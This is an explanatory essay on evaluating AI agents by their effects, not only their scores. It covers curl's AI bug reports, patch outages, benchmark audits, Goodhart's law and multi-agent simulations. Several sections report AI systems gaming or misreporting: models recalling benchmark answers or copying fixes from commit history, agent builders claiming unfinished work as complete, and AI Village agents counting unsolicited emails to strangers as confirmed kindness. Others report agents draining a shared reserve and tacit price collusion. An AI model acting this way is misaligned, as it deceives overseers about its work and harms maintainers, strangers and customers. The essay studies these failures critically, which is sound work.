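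In October the key maintainers were overloaded again, and the project began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could share the work. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. The team had considered dismissing the lowest-severity vulnerabilities altogether, but someone else would then have registered them through the appeals process of the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities. So the people who run an arena may not have the final say on what counts as a fault in it.

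On this evidence, curl's users were probably better off in 2026 than if the flaws had stayed in the code, but its maintainers were under more strain than before the AI reports began. Whether the arena improved depends partly on how much weight we give the maintainers and how long a period we consider, because exhausted maintainers may eventually leave, which would hurt users too.

The comparison also depends on which counterfactual the evaluator uses. If nobody had these AI tools, many of the flaws would have stayed hidden from attackers too. But withdrawing one scanner would not take the tools away from anyone else. Stenberg similarly says that if curl had not asked for the scan, other people would probably have found the same problems. An evaluator of a single scanner should therefore compare curl after the scan with how curl would be without it, assuming everyone else still has AI.

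The project already uses something like guardrail metrics for its code. It runs 24 performance tests and sets a threshold for each to catch slow declines. When developers reduced how often a download requests memory, one change made a central data structure larger than they wanted. A similar limit on the hours maintainers spend on reports could have prompted a pause before anyone's family became worried.

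### From patches to outages

A fix protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, and installing it can break something else. AI has sharply increased the number of fixes to install. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). ProPublica reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws in Microsoft's software faster than the company's engineers could patch them.

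*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes a string of technology failures that same November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, among others. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The report suggests only an indirect connection to AI, in which AI tools uncover flaws and organisations can cause new glitches by rushing to patch them.

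The most specific claim is about an internal network at the National Security Agency that went down on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches that followed an alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws. The agency said only that the network had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. That maintenance could have included patching, but the agency did not confirm Clayton's explanation.

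The Straits Times goes further and reports that cybersecurity experts and US officials think the rush to patch is likely a major factor in the recent disruptions, while acknowledging that the causes remain unclear. One of the experts, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security, says emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. This makes the link plausible, but nobody has yet shown how many of the November outages rushed patches caused.

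The outages raise the question of where an arena like curl's should end. If it includes only the software project, every good patch is an improvement. If it also includes the organisations that install the patches, an evaluator has to count the outages that come with installing some of them, as well as any attacks the patches prevent. About 100,000 vulnerabilities became public in 2026, according to Josh Bressers of the cybersecurity firm VulnCheck, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. That low rate suggests that many urgent patches guard against attacks that would never have come, though it may be low partly because people patched in time.

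The measurement period also matters. An outage caused by a patch is visible within minutes, while the attack it prevents might not have come for years. A one-week evaluation would therefore tend to favour leaving systems unpatched.

### Frameworks that look beyond the model

Some researchers have argued for several years that evaluators should look at such effects. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes evaluating AI safety at three layers. Capability evaluation tests the system and its outputs in isolation. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens when people use the system, which depends on who they are and what they want. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on the surrounding institutions, economy and environment, including effects that appear only when very many people use the system.

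For example, a capability test can show whether a system tends to produce misinformation, but evaluators need to study its users to learn whether anyone believes it. Misinformation might also change how much a whole society trusts public media, which neither kind of study would detect.

In the curl case, the first layer would include how many of the scanner's 45 findings were real. The second would include the time maintainers spend reading reports hundreds of lines long, and the third would include the strain on other software projects and any outages from hurried patches. Most compliance tests with simulated customers belong to the first layer. The framework was designed to find risks of harm, so an evaluator judging whether an arena improved also has to count the benefits at each layer.

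In late 2025, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a paper about disagreement among the people who label data for AI, still used the three layers to explain why tests of a model alone can't establish real-world harm. The layers are harder to measure than to name, and the third is especially difficult because it has no natural boundary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to put part of this approach into practice through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three levels of testing. Model testing confirms that an application can do what its makers claim, and red teaming puts it under stress to provoke failures. Field testing examines the positive and negative impacts that may arise in normal use, so it covers benefits from the start, unlike Weidinger's framework.

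NIST has reported on ARIA 0.1, a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes its three scenarios, TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Evaluators annotated the conversations and gave the testers questionnaires. Those methods can show how an application responded to the people who tried it. An evaluator would have to follow users for weeks after the conversation to learn whether a meal planner improved their diets, and would also need data on non-users to learn whether it affected anyone else.

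The pilot's report lists further work on the measuring method, including better ways to express how uncertain its scores are. NIST has said the programme may expand to wider impacts, such as effects on the workforce, if resources allow. That would bring it closer to Weidinger's third layer, which would include the burden on people like curl's maintainers.

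## Why can output scores rise while real value does not?

Following patients or maintainers for months takes time and money, so most evaluators score what an agent produces and treat the score as a proxy for the good it does. These scores can rise fast. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks, went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

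A score can rise more than real value because the test leaves out something that matters, or because the top-scoring model was partly lucky. Developers and agents can also game the test, and some proxies stop tracking value once someone tries to raise them.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on British monetary policy that a pattern in the data tends to break down once someone relies on it to control the economy. For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in circulation, and try to restrain spending by restricting money. The old relationship then weakens, even if nobody cheats, because banks and borrowers find other ways to lend and pay.

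The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997. Taken literally, her version would rule out every target, whereas Goodhart described a tendency.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied social programmes in the 1970s, warned that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. One of his examples was police forces judged by the share of crimes they cleared up. Detectives could offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which raised the clearance rate but meant that the burglars who admitted the most got off lightly. Both effects matter when evaluating agents, because a corrupted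 score misleads the evaluator and a distorted process harms the arena. For example, curl's bounty harmed the arena when it attracted made-up reports.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail. The table applies them to a company that uses closed support tickets as a proxy for solved problems.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with closed tickets |
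|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly error, so picking the highest score also picks a large error | The agent that closed the most tickets happened to get easy customers |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones | An agent that closes 80% of tickets may solve more than one that closes 60%, but an agent that closes all of them is probably not solving them all |
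| Causal | The proxy and the goal move together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal | Solving a problem leads to a closed ticket, but closing the ticket does not solve the problem |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims learns the measure and exploits it | A supplier paid per closed ticket splits each complaint into three |

Several of these problems can occur at once, but they need different remedies. Testing on fresh data will show whether an agent scored well by luck, but it won't help a company that rewards closing tickets when doing so benefits nobody.

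### What automated tests leave out

A test suite checks what a program does with the inputs that someone thought to test. The program's maintainers also care whether new code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and breaks anything the tests don't cover. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much these omissions matter.

The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

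Maintainers can disagree with one another and with decisions their own project made years ago. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without revealing who wrote each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated ones, compared with 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23% of attempts, or 33% after adjustment. Even on the adjusted scale, maintainers would have rejected about four in ten of the patches that passed, which METR describes as roughly half.

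METR's margin of error understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap because it leaves out the sampling error in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human patches and could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style. They rejected others because the patches did not fix the reported fault or broke other code, failures that the tests were meant to catch but missed.

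METR cautions that the study does not show that agents are unable to write acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial. Maintainers judged patches for old issues without their usual automatic checks, and they might have recognised a patch their project had already merged. But METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

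The study also offers only weak evidence about change over time. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study supports the claim that test scores overstated how useful the patches were, but it doesn't show that usefulness stayed the same while the scores rose.

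Whether reviewers accept a change depends on more than the code. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 85.4% of respondents were willing to accept, without asking for more explanation, a human-written documentation change that had passed all automatic checks, compared with 66.9% for an AI-written one. Acceptance rates in ordinary projects therefore partly measure what reviewers think of AI. METR's maintainers, however, did not know who had written the patches, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

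Output scores also reflect how busy a project is. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes from AI agents and found that 17.3% had been inactive for a long time. In another 5.9%, a different change had replaced the agent's. Even a merged patch is only an output, and merging it does not establish that the project improved.

Some newer benchmarks try to include what the tests missed. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and specified what would stop them from merging a solution, such as changes to unrelated files. Programs and LLM judges check each patch against those criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Anthropic's *Working at the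 frontier* later reported about 30% for Claude Fable 5 on the hardest set. This large improvement in a few months suggests that METR was right not to treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. But both companies have products to sell, and the merging criteria are still a proxy, which developers can now optimize for.

Partial credit can hide another kind of omission. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that places agents in a simulated software company where requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. The figures can differ this much because the first counts individual tests and the second counts whole assignments. An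 agent with a 63% chance of passing each of six independent tests would pass all six only about 6% of the time. Which figure matters depends on whether the employer can use work that is two-thirds finished.

### Why the highest score is partly error

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent on 100 tasks each, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about five points, and the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. The developer releases that version as a nine-point improvement, but it succeeds no more often for users than the previous one did. If the developer tested it again on new tasks, its score would probably fall back to about 60%.

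Usually some versions really are better than others. In the simplest case, each score is the sum of true value and an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Then

expected lead in value = *r* × lead in score, where *r* = var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)).

If value and error vary equally, *r* is one half, and an agent that scores ten points above average has a true value about five points above average. Random error shrinks the gain from choosing the highest score but doesn't reverse it. The error matters most among the highest-scoring agents, where the true differences may be small.

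Errors in a benchmark aren't always random, though, as the retirement of SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

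At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that gives the function a different name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI had picked out because models often failed them. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The leading models were within about three points of that, so most of the room left for improvement was in tasks that an excellent programmer could hardly pass without inside knowledge.

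The models had already seen information about some of the tasks during training. The tasks come from public projects whose code many AI developers use for training. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it.

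This case combines the regressional and extremal variants. According to OpenAI, the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress early on, because models still had many fair tasks left to solve. As scores neared the top, extra points came increasingly from having seen the answers, so choosing the highest-scoring model partly meant choosing the one that best remembered the test. OpenAI's probe shows that models remembered some answers, but it doesn't show how many points this added.

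OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed its instructions would fail.

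Some tests were too strict and others too lenient. The engineers identified tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. These errors don't usefully cancel out. If about 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of all tasks, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be good solutions that happened to match an arbitrary test. Others may be incomplete or copied, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between them.

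### Gaming the measure

According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had found the correct solution in a project's commit history, the record of past changes, instead of solving the task. After the firm replaced the benchmark, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. The replacement test may have differed in other ways, so the change in rank doesn't show which models copied. But a buyer who relied on the old index could have chosen a different product for reasons that had little to do with programming skill.

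An agent can also tailor its work to a test without breaking any rule. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then tested the results on cases the builders had not seen. The builders tended to tailor their work to the cases they could see, and sometimes claimed to have finished work that was incomplete according to their records. When the task was to raise an existing agent's performance, no builder closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average.

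Something similar happened outside a benchmark in December 2025, when agents kept their own score. The AI Village is a project that gives agents from several companies their own computers and email accounts, puts them in a shared chat, and publishes what they do. On 22 December, its operators asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week, according to the message reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

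Many of the agents sent thank-you emails to programmers and teachers who had never contacted them. They were strict about verification, but they verified only that an email had gone out. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, recovered the logs for one message from Claude Opus 4.5 to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. The agent found his address in the record of an old code change. It recorded the act as complete once Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and the count in its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59, though Pike had not replied. He later responded furiously in public.

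By the end of Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts. AI Digest's account of the week mentions one confirmed warm response, from a chair-caning business in Canada. By the operators' rule, the score was therefore about 1, not 157. Two programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, wrote back to complain.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that account, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. It opens with the claim that the agents sent hundreds of emails, but the only total it gives is 157 acts, some of which may not have been emails. It also places van Rossum's complaint 18 minutes before the logged time of the agent's email to him. The AI Village operators give no figure for the kindness emails in their review of the year. They mention about 300 emails from the agents, but those were for earlier goals, and most went to addresses that did not exist.

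The operators' review acknowledges that some people experienced the emails as spam. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email and should probably have done so sooner. He thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time. Willison objected to letting agents email strangers at all without a person reviewing the messages. The emails clearly annoyed several recipients, but it is unclear how many people received them or how most of them felt.

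The operators had chosen a sensible measure, but the agents replaced it with one they could satisfy on their own. The published logs contain no evidence that they meant to cheat. By the agents' tally, the week was very successful. The original measure was also flawed, because it counted thanks but subtracted nothing for annoyance. An agent that pleased two people and irritated 200 would score higher than one that pleased one person and irritated nobody. Counting complaints as a guardrail metric would have exposed the problem earlier.

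### When acting on the proxy breaks the link

A proxy can fail even when everyone is honest, the measurements are accurate and nobody has picked out results that were good by chance. A well-known example comes from medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if their hearts often produced extra, irregular beats. Several drugs suppressed those beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the reasonable hope of preventing deaths.

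The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested that hope. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs, and only those whose irregular beats subsided entered the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Debra Echt and colleagues, 1991) reports the results for two of the drugs. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo (3.5%). The investigators had stopped that part of the trial early because of the deaths.

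The drugs succeeded on the proxy, since they had suppressed irregular beats in everyone in the main trial. But irregular beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs also appear to have caused other, more dangerous rhythms. Doctors could not have detected this harm by watching only their own patients, because those patients' heart traces improved and some would have died anyway. Detecting it required comparing them with similar patients who did not get the drug.

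In many software projects, good tests are a sign of careful developers, so a manager might count test files as a proxy for reliable code. But an agent can write test files without taking that care. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained only weak explicit checks, or none, of whether the code gave the right result. A test like that runs the code and may catch a crash, but will usually miss a wrong answer. A rule requiring a test file with every change would therefore give far less protection than it seems to, though the figure alone doesn't show that agents write worse tests than people do. The length of a code review has a similar weakness as a proxy for its quality.

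FrontierCode addresses this problem directly by running the agent's tests on the original, faulty program and requiring them to fail. A test that passes on both the broken and the repaired version has not detected the fault. This check brings the proxy closer to what the manager wanted the test files for.

### When is a proxy safe to use?

Medical researchers call a measure that stands in for what patients care about a surrogate endpoint. The statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid one in 1989. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. The treatment has to affect both *S* and *T*, and *S* has to predict *T*. The hardest condition is that once *S* is known, knowing *Z* tells us nothing more about *T*:

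P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must show up in the surrogate. This condition failed in CAST. Irregular beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also affected survival in a way that the count of irregular beats did not reflect.

The same test applies to agents. Suppose a company wants to judge a support agent by how many tickets stay closed for 30 days. Customers probably do reopen tickets when their problems aren't solved. But if the agent is so tiresome that people give up, more tickets will stay closed while fewer problems get solved. The agent would then affect customers in a way that the proxy either misses or scores as an improvement.

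A single trial can rarely establish Prentice's last condition, since a small trial may fail to detect the part of the effect that bypasses the surrogate. Statisticians therefore also compare many trials to see whether treatments that changed the surrogate more also changed the outcome more. Much of the evidence for using blood pressure as a surrogate comes from trials in which several kinds of drug lowered it and strokes became rarer. Evaluators of agents could do the same by measuring both ticket closures and solved problems in several deployments. A correlation across customers in one deployment is much weaker evidence, because easy problems are more likely to be solved and their tickets are more likely to stay closed, whatever the agent does.

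Even a well-supported surrogate may not hold for a new kind of treatment. A new drug might lower blood pressure by a different mechanism, and a new model or rewritten brief can likewise change how an agent gets its results. After such a change, the link between the score and real value needs checking again, at least on a sample of cases.

Prentice's conditions were also not designed for treatments that adapt to the surrogate. If a developer trains an agent to raise a score, or uses the score to choose among many versions, past agreement between the score and the outcome is only a partial guide. Hidden tests and new tasks help by making the score harder to optimize directly. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that coding leaderboards should not be trusted without an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements that the tests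 assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. These measures address noise and gaming, but showing that a higher score benefits anyone still requires examining the arena.

A proxy can be safe for some decisions and not for others. Developers can use a quick test score to find bugs or to choose which versions to test in a proper trial, because a mistake at that stage does little harm and the trial should catch it. The score must be much more reliable if they use it to decide whether to deploy an agent in a clinic.

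Automated tests may still be useful for rejecting patches, even though passing them is a poor reason to merge one. METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. However, the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit found many unfair rejections among the tasks that a strong model kept failing. Evaluators can therefore use the tests to discard poor patches on ordinary tasks, but should be cautious about ranking the best agents by the few tasks that nearly all of them fail.

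## How can agents obey their briefs and leave the arena worse off?

Even a perfect test of one agent's work would miss harm that arises when many agents act at once. Suppose 10,000 people each tell an agent to get them the earliest appointment at the same clinic. One agent can help its user without causing problems for anyone else. But if all 10,000 check the booking page once a minute, the page receives about 167 requests a second and may stop loading, and then people without an agent can't book either. An evaluator who read any one agent's trace would find that it followed its instructions and made a modest number of requests.

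This case belongs in the top right cell of the grid of compliance and effect, where the brief is the obvious place to look for the cause. But this brief does harm only when thousands of agents have it, so the evaluator has to test agents together and measure the arena they share. Most research of this kind uses simulations, where researchers can change one condition at a time but have to invent the arena.

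### Overdrawing a shared reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four households that produce electricity by day and need it at night, each run by a copy of the same language model. Each household needed 10 kWh a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, so it was 2.75 kWh short, and the four together were 11 kWh short. An agent could draw on a shared reserve or switch off some of its demand. The utility grid supplied anything still missing, and the researchers counted that amount as a loss.

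Each agent's brief was to keep its own electricity on throughout the run. The brief included no instruction to protect the reserve, though it did include a warning that heavy use could reduce later capacity for the whole group. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

The reserve renewed itself each day in the way that a fish stock does. If *S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* its capacity and *r* a growth rate, then

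renewal = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*).

Renewal is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and peaks at *rK*/4 when it is half full. Each run began with 30 kWh in a 60 kWh reserve and lasted 24 rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only *r*, so that the households' 11 kWh was sometimes less than peak renewal and sometimes more.

The "reserve gap" measures the damage. It is any nightly shortfall below the level at which the reserve renews fastest, as a fraction of that level, averaged over all rounds. If that level is 30 kWh and the reserve ends every night at 15 kWh, the gap is 0.5. The table gives the average gap over ten runs for each model and condition.

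| Peak renewal per round | Demand ÷ peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

In the scarcest condition, the agents' combined requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak renewal across the three models. Each agent requested about 2.8 kWh per night, almost exactly what its household lacked, so an evaluator who looked at one agent would see a reasonable request. Yet the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. The households then had to take electricity from the grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

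The sharp threshold reflects the simulation more than the models. A simple program that requested 2.75 kWh every night would also preserve the reserve in the top two rows and drain it in the others. In the scarcest condition, it would empty the reserve by about the tenth round, whereas the models took 14 to 20 rounds on average. The models therefore did somewhat better than a program with no foresight, but they still requested too much to preserve the reserve.

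Scarcity might have made an empty reserve unavoidable, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a social planner would do. They had a computer search for the one policy that would give the group the best electricity service if all four households followed it, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The planner's reserve gap was zero in every condition. Even in the scarcest one, the households had to do without only 1.83 kWh a night between them, less than 5% of their total demand, to hold the reserve at its best level. Once the reserve was empty, it stopped renewing, and they lacked the full 11 kWh.

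The brief set no limit on total withdrawals, so compliance scoring provides no benchmark for them. The planner provides one by showing how much of the damage to the arena was avoidable under the same physical limits. The search covered only simple policies, but that doesn't weaken the conclusion, because one of them was enough to preserve the reserve.

A further calculation suggests that selfish briefs weren't the only cause. The reserve also survived when each simulated household looked after only itself but valued the future as much as the planner did. When households valued each round 10% less than the one before, the reserve ran down, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions, close to the worst of the models' results. The agents acted as if they were impatient, but the experiment can't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood renewal or failed to coordinate.

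This is therefore an imperfect example of obedience. The agents broke no rule, but each was supposed to keep its power on throughout the run, and draining the reserve worked against that. To cover the whole shortfall alone, an agent would have had to cut its nightly request to the reserve by about two thirds, and all four would have shared the benefit. A higher reasoning setting reduced Gemini's gap in the scarcest condition from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't help the other two models.

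### Congestion and what prompts can fix

A shared resource can also fail because too many agents request it at once. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. If their requests added up to more than 20, the server multiplied each request by (20 ÷ total)². When every agent asks for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others still ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, they get 2 each. Any single agent gets more by making the larger request, so an evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would prefer the one that asked for more.

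Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. One told the agents to put the quality of their own work first, a second told them to put avoiding overload first, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third prompts reduced the overload, but none ended it. Some agents kept their requests high and counted on the others to cut back.

In another experiment, three agents had to divide the three steps of a project between them, and the prompt warned that the project would fail if any step remained unclaimed after five rounds. When two of the steps offered low rewards, the agents left work unclaimed in all three runs. Each agent's choice made sense given its instruction to seek rewards, since another agent might take the low-reward steps.

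Changing the rules sometimes worked better. In a simulated queue for a processor, an agent that finished a stage of its work could move another agent to the front for free. Two agents tended to promote each other while the third ran out of time it could afford. This happened less often when Huang and colleagues charged $80 per promotion.

A new prompt that made one agent the coordinator also seemed to help. Three agents with conflicting customs had to agree on a plan, while a fourth summarised their positions and scored their agreement out of 10. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, its scores rose above 8 within a few rounds in all three runs. Without proposals, the scores stayed near 5 in two of three runs. But the fourth agent was scoring the results of its own mediation.

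Congestion has already caused trouble outside simulations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites small code-hosting websites that went offline because crawlers, programs that collect web pages, were competing to download training data. Each page request looks like an ordinary visit, but the combined traffic resembled a deliberate attack, though nobody had intended one.

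### Why larger groups can do worse

Willis and colleagues' main experiment tested how a group's size affects its welfare. They asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. Half the instructions told the model to be selfish, in words such as "self-interested", and half told it to be public-spirited. The model described its strategy in plain language, then turned it into a program. These programs are simpler than agents that use tools, but researchers can run hundreds of them together and read each one beforehand.

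In the public-goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. Each player ends the round with two units if everyone contributes and one if nobody does. In a group of four, a player who contributes gets half a unit back from their own contribution. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only about 0.03 and so loses almost the whole unit.

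The other two games had a similar conflict. In one, a disaster struck unless at least half the players paid to prevent it. In the other, players harvested a resource that recovered only if enough of them held back.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who had earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, they measured the group's total reward on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

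| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the larger groups, 81% to 91% of users ended up with selfish agents. In groups of four, some groups happened to consist entirely of public-spirited agents, and they earned enough for others to copy them. That rarely happens in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also varied how strongly users respond to one another's earnings, which changed the percentages, but larger groups still carried more risk.

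A user who chooses a selfish agent gets what they asked for, and reading its program would confirm that. Even a public-spirited strategy can work in a small group and fail in a larger one. In the resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 they reached only 50% of the scale even when every agent was public-spirited. Developers could look for such failures before release by running a model against copies of itself in groups of different sizes, which costs less than a field trial.

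Letting agents see more of one another's choices doesn't necessarily help the group. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran six games with ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B. In three games where individual and group interests conflicted, welfare tended to fall as the agents saw more of each other's past choices. In the public-goods game, the group did best when agents saw none of them. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to agents reacting to each other, which can spread free-riding as easily as cooperation. They tested only this one small model, so transparency may not backfire in other systems, but the result is a reason to test it before relying on it.

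### Prices that hurt customers

Agents can also serve everyone who deploys them while harming other people. Suppose two shops each tell an agent to maximise long-term profit. If both agents learn that price cuts start price wars, they may keep prices high without exchanging a message, and the shops profit at their customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents could reach such prices without being instructed to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still happens when the sellers differ. Most of their agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents set prices repeatedly and saw their own sales and profits, but not the formula for customer demand. A "patient" agent was prompted to maximise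 profit over a long period. The study compared the agents' prices with the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents on models of different sizes | 21% |
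| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

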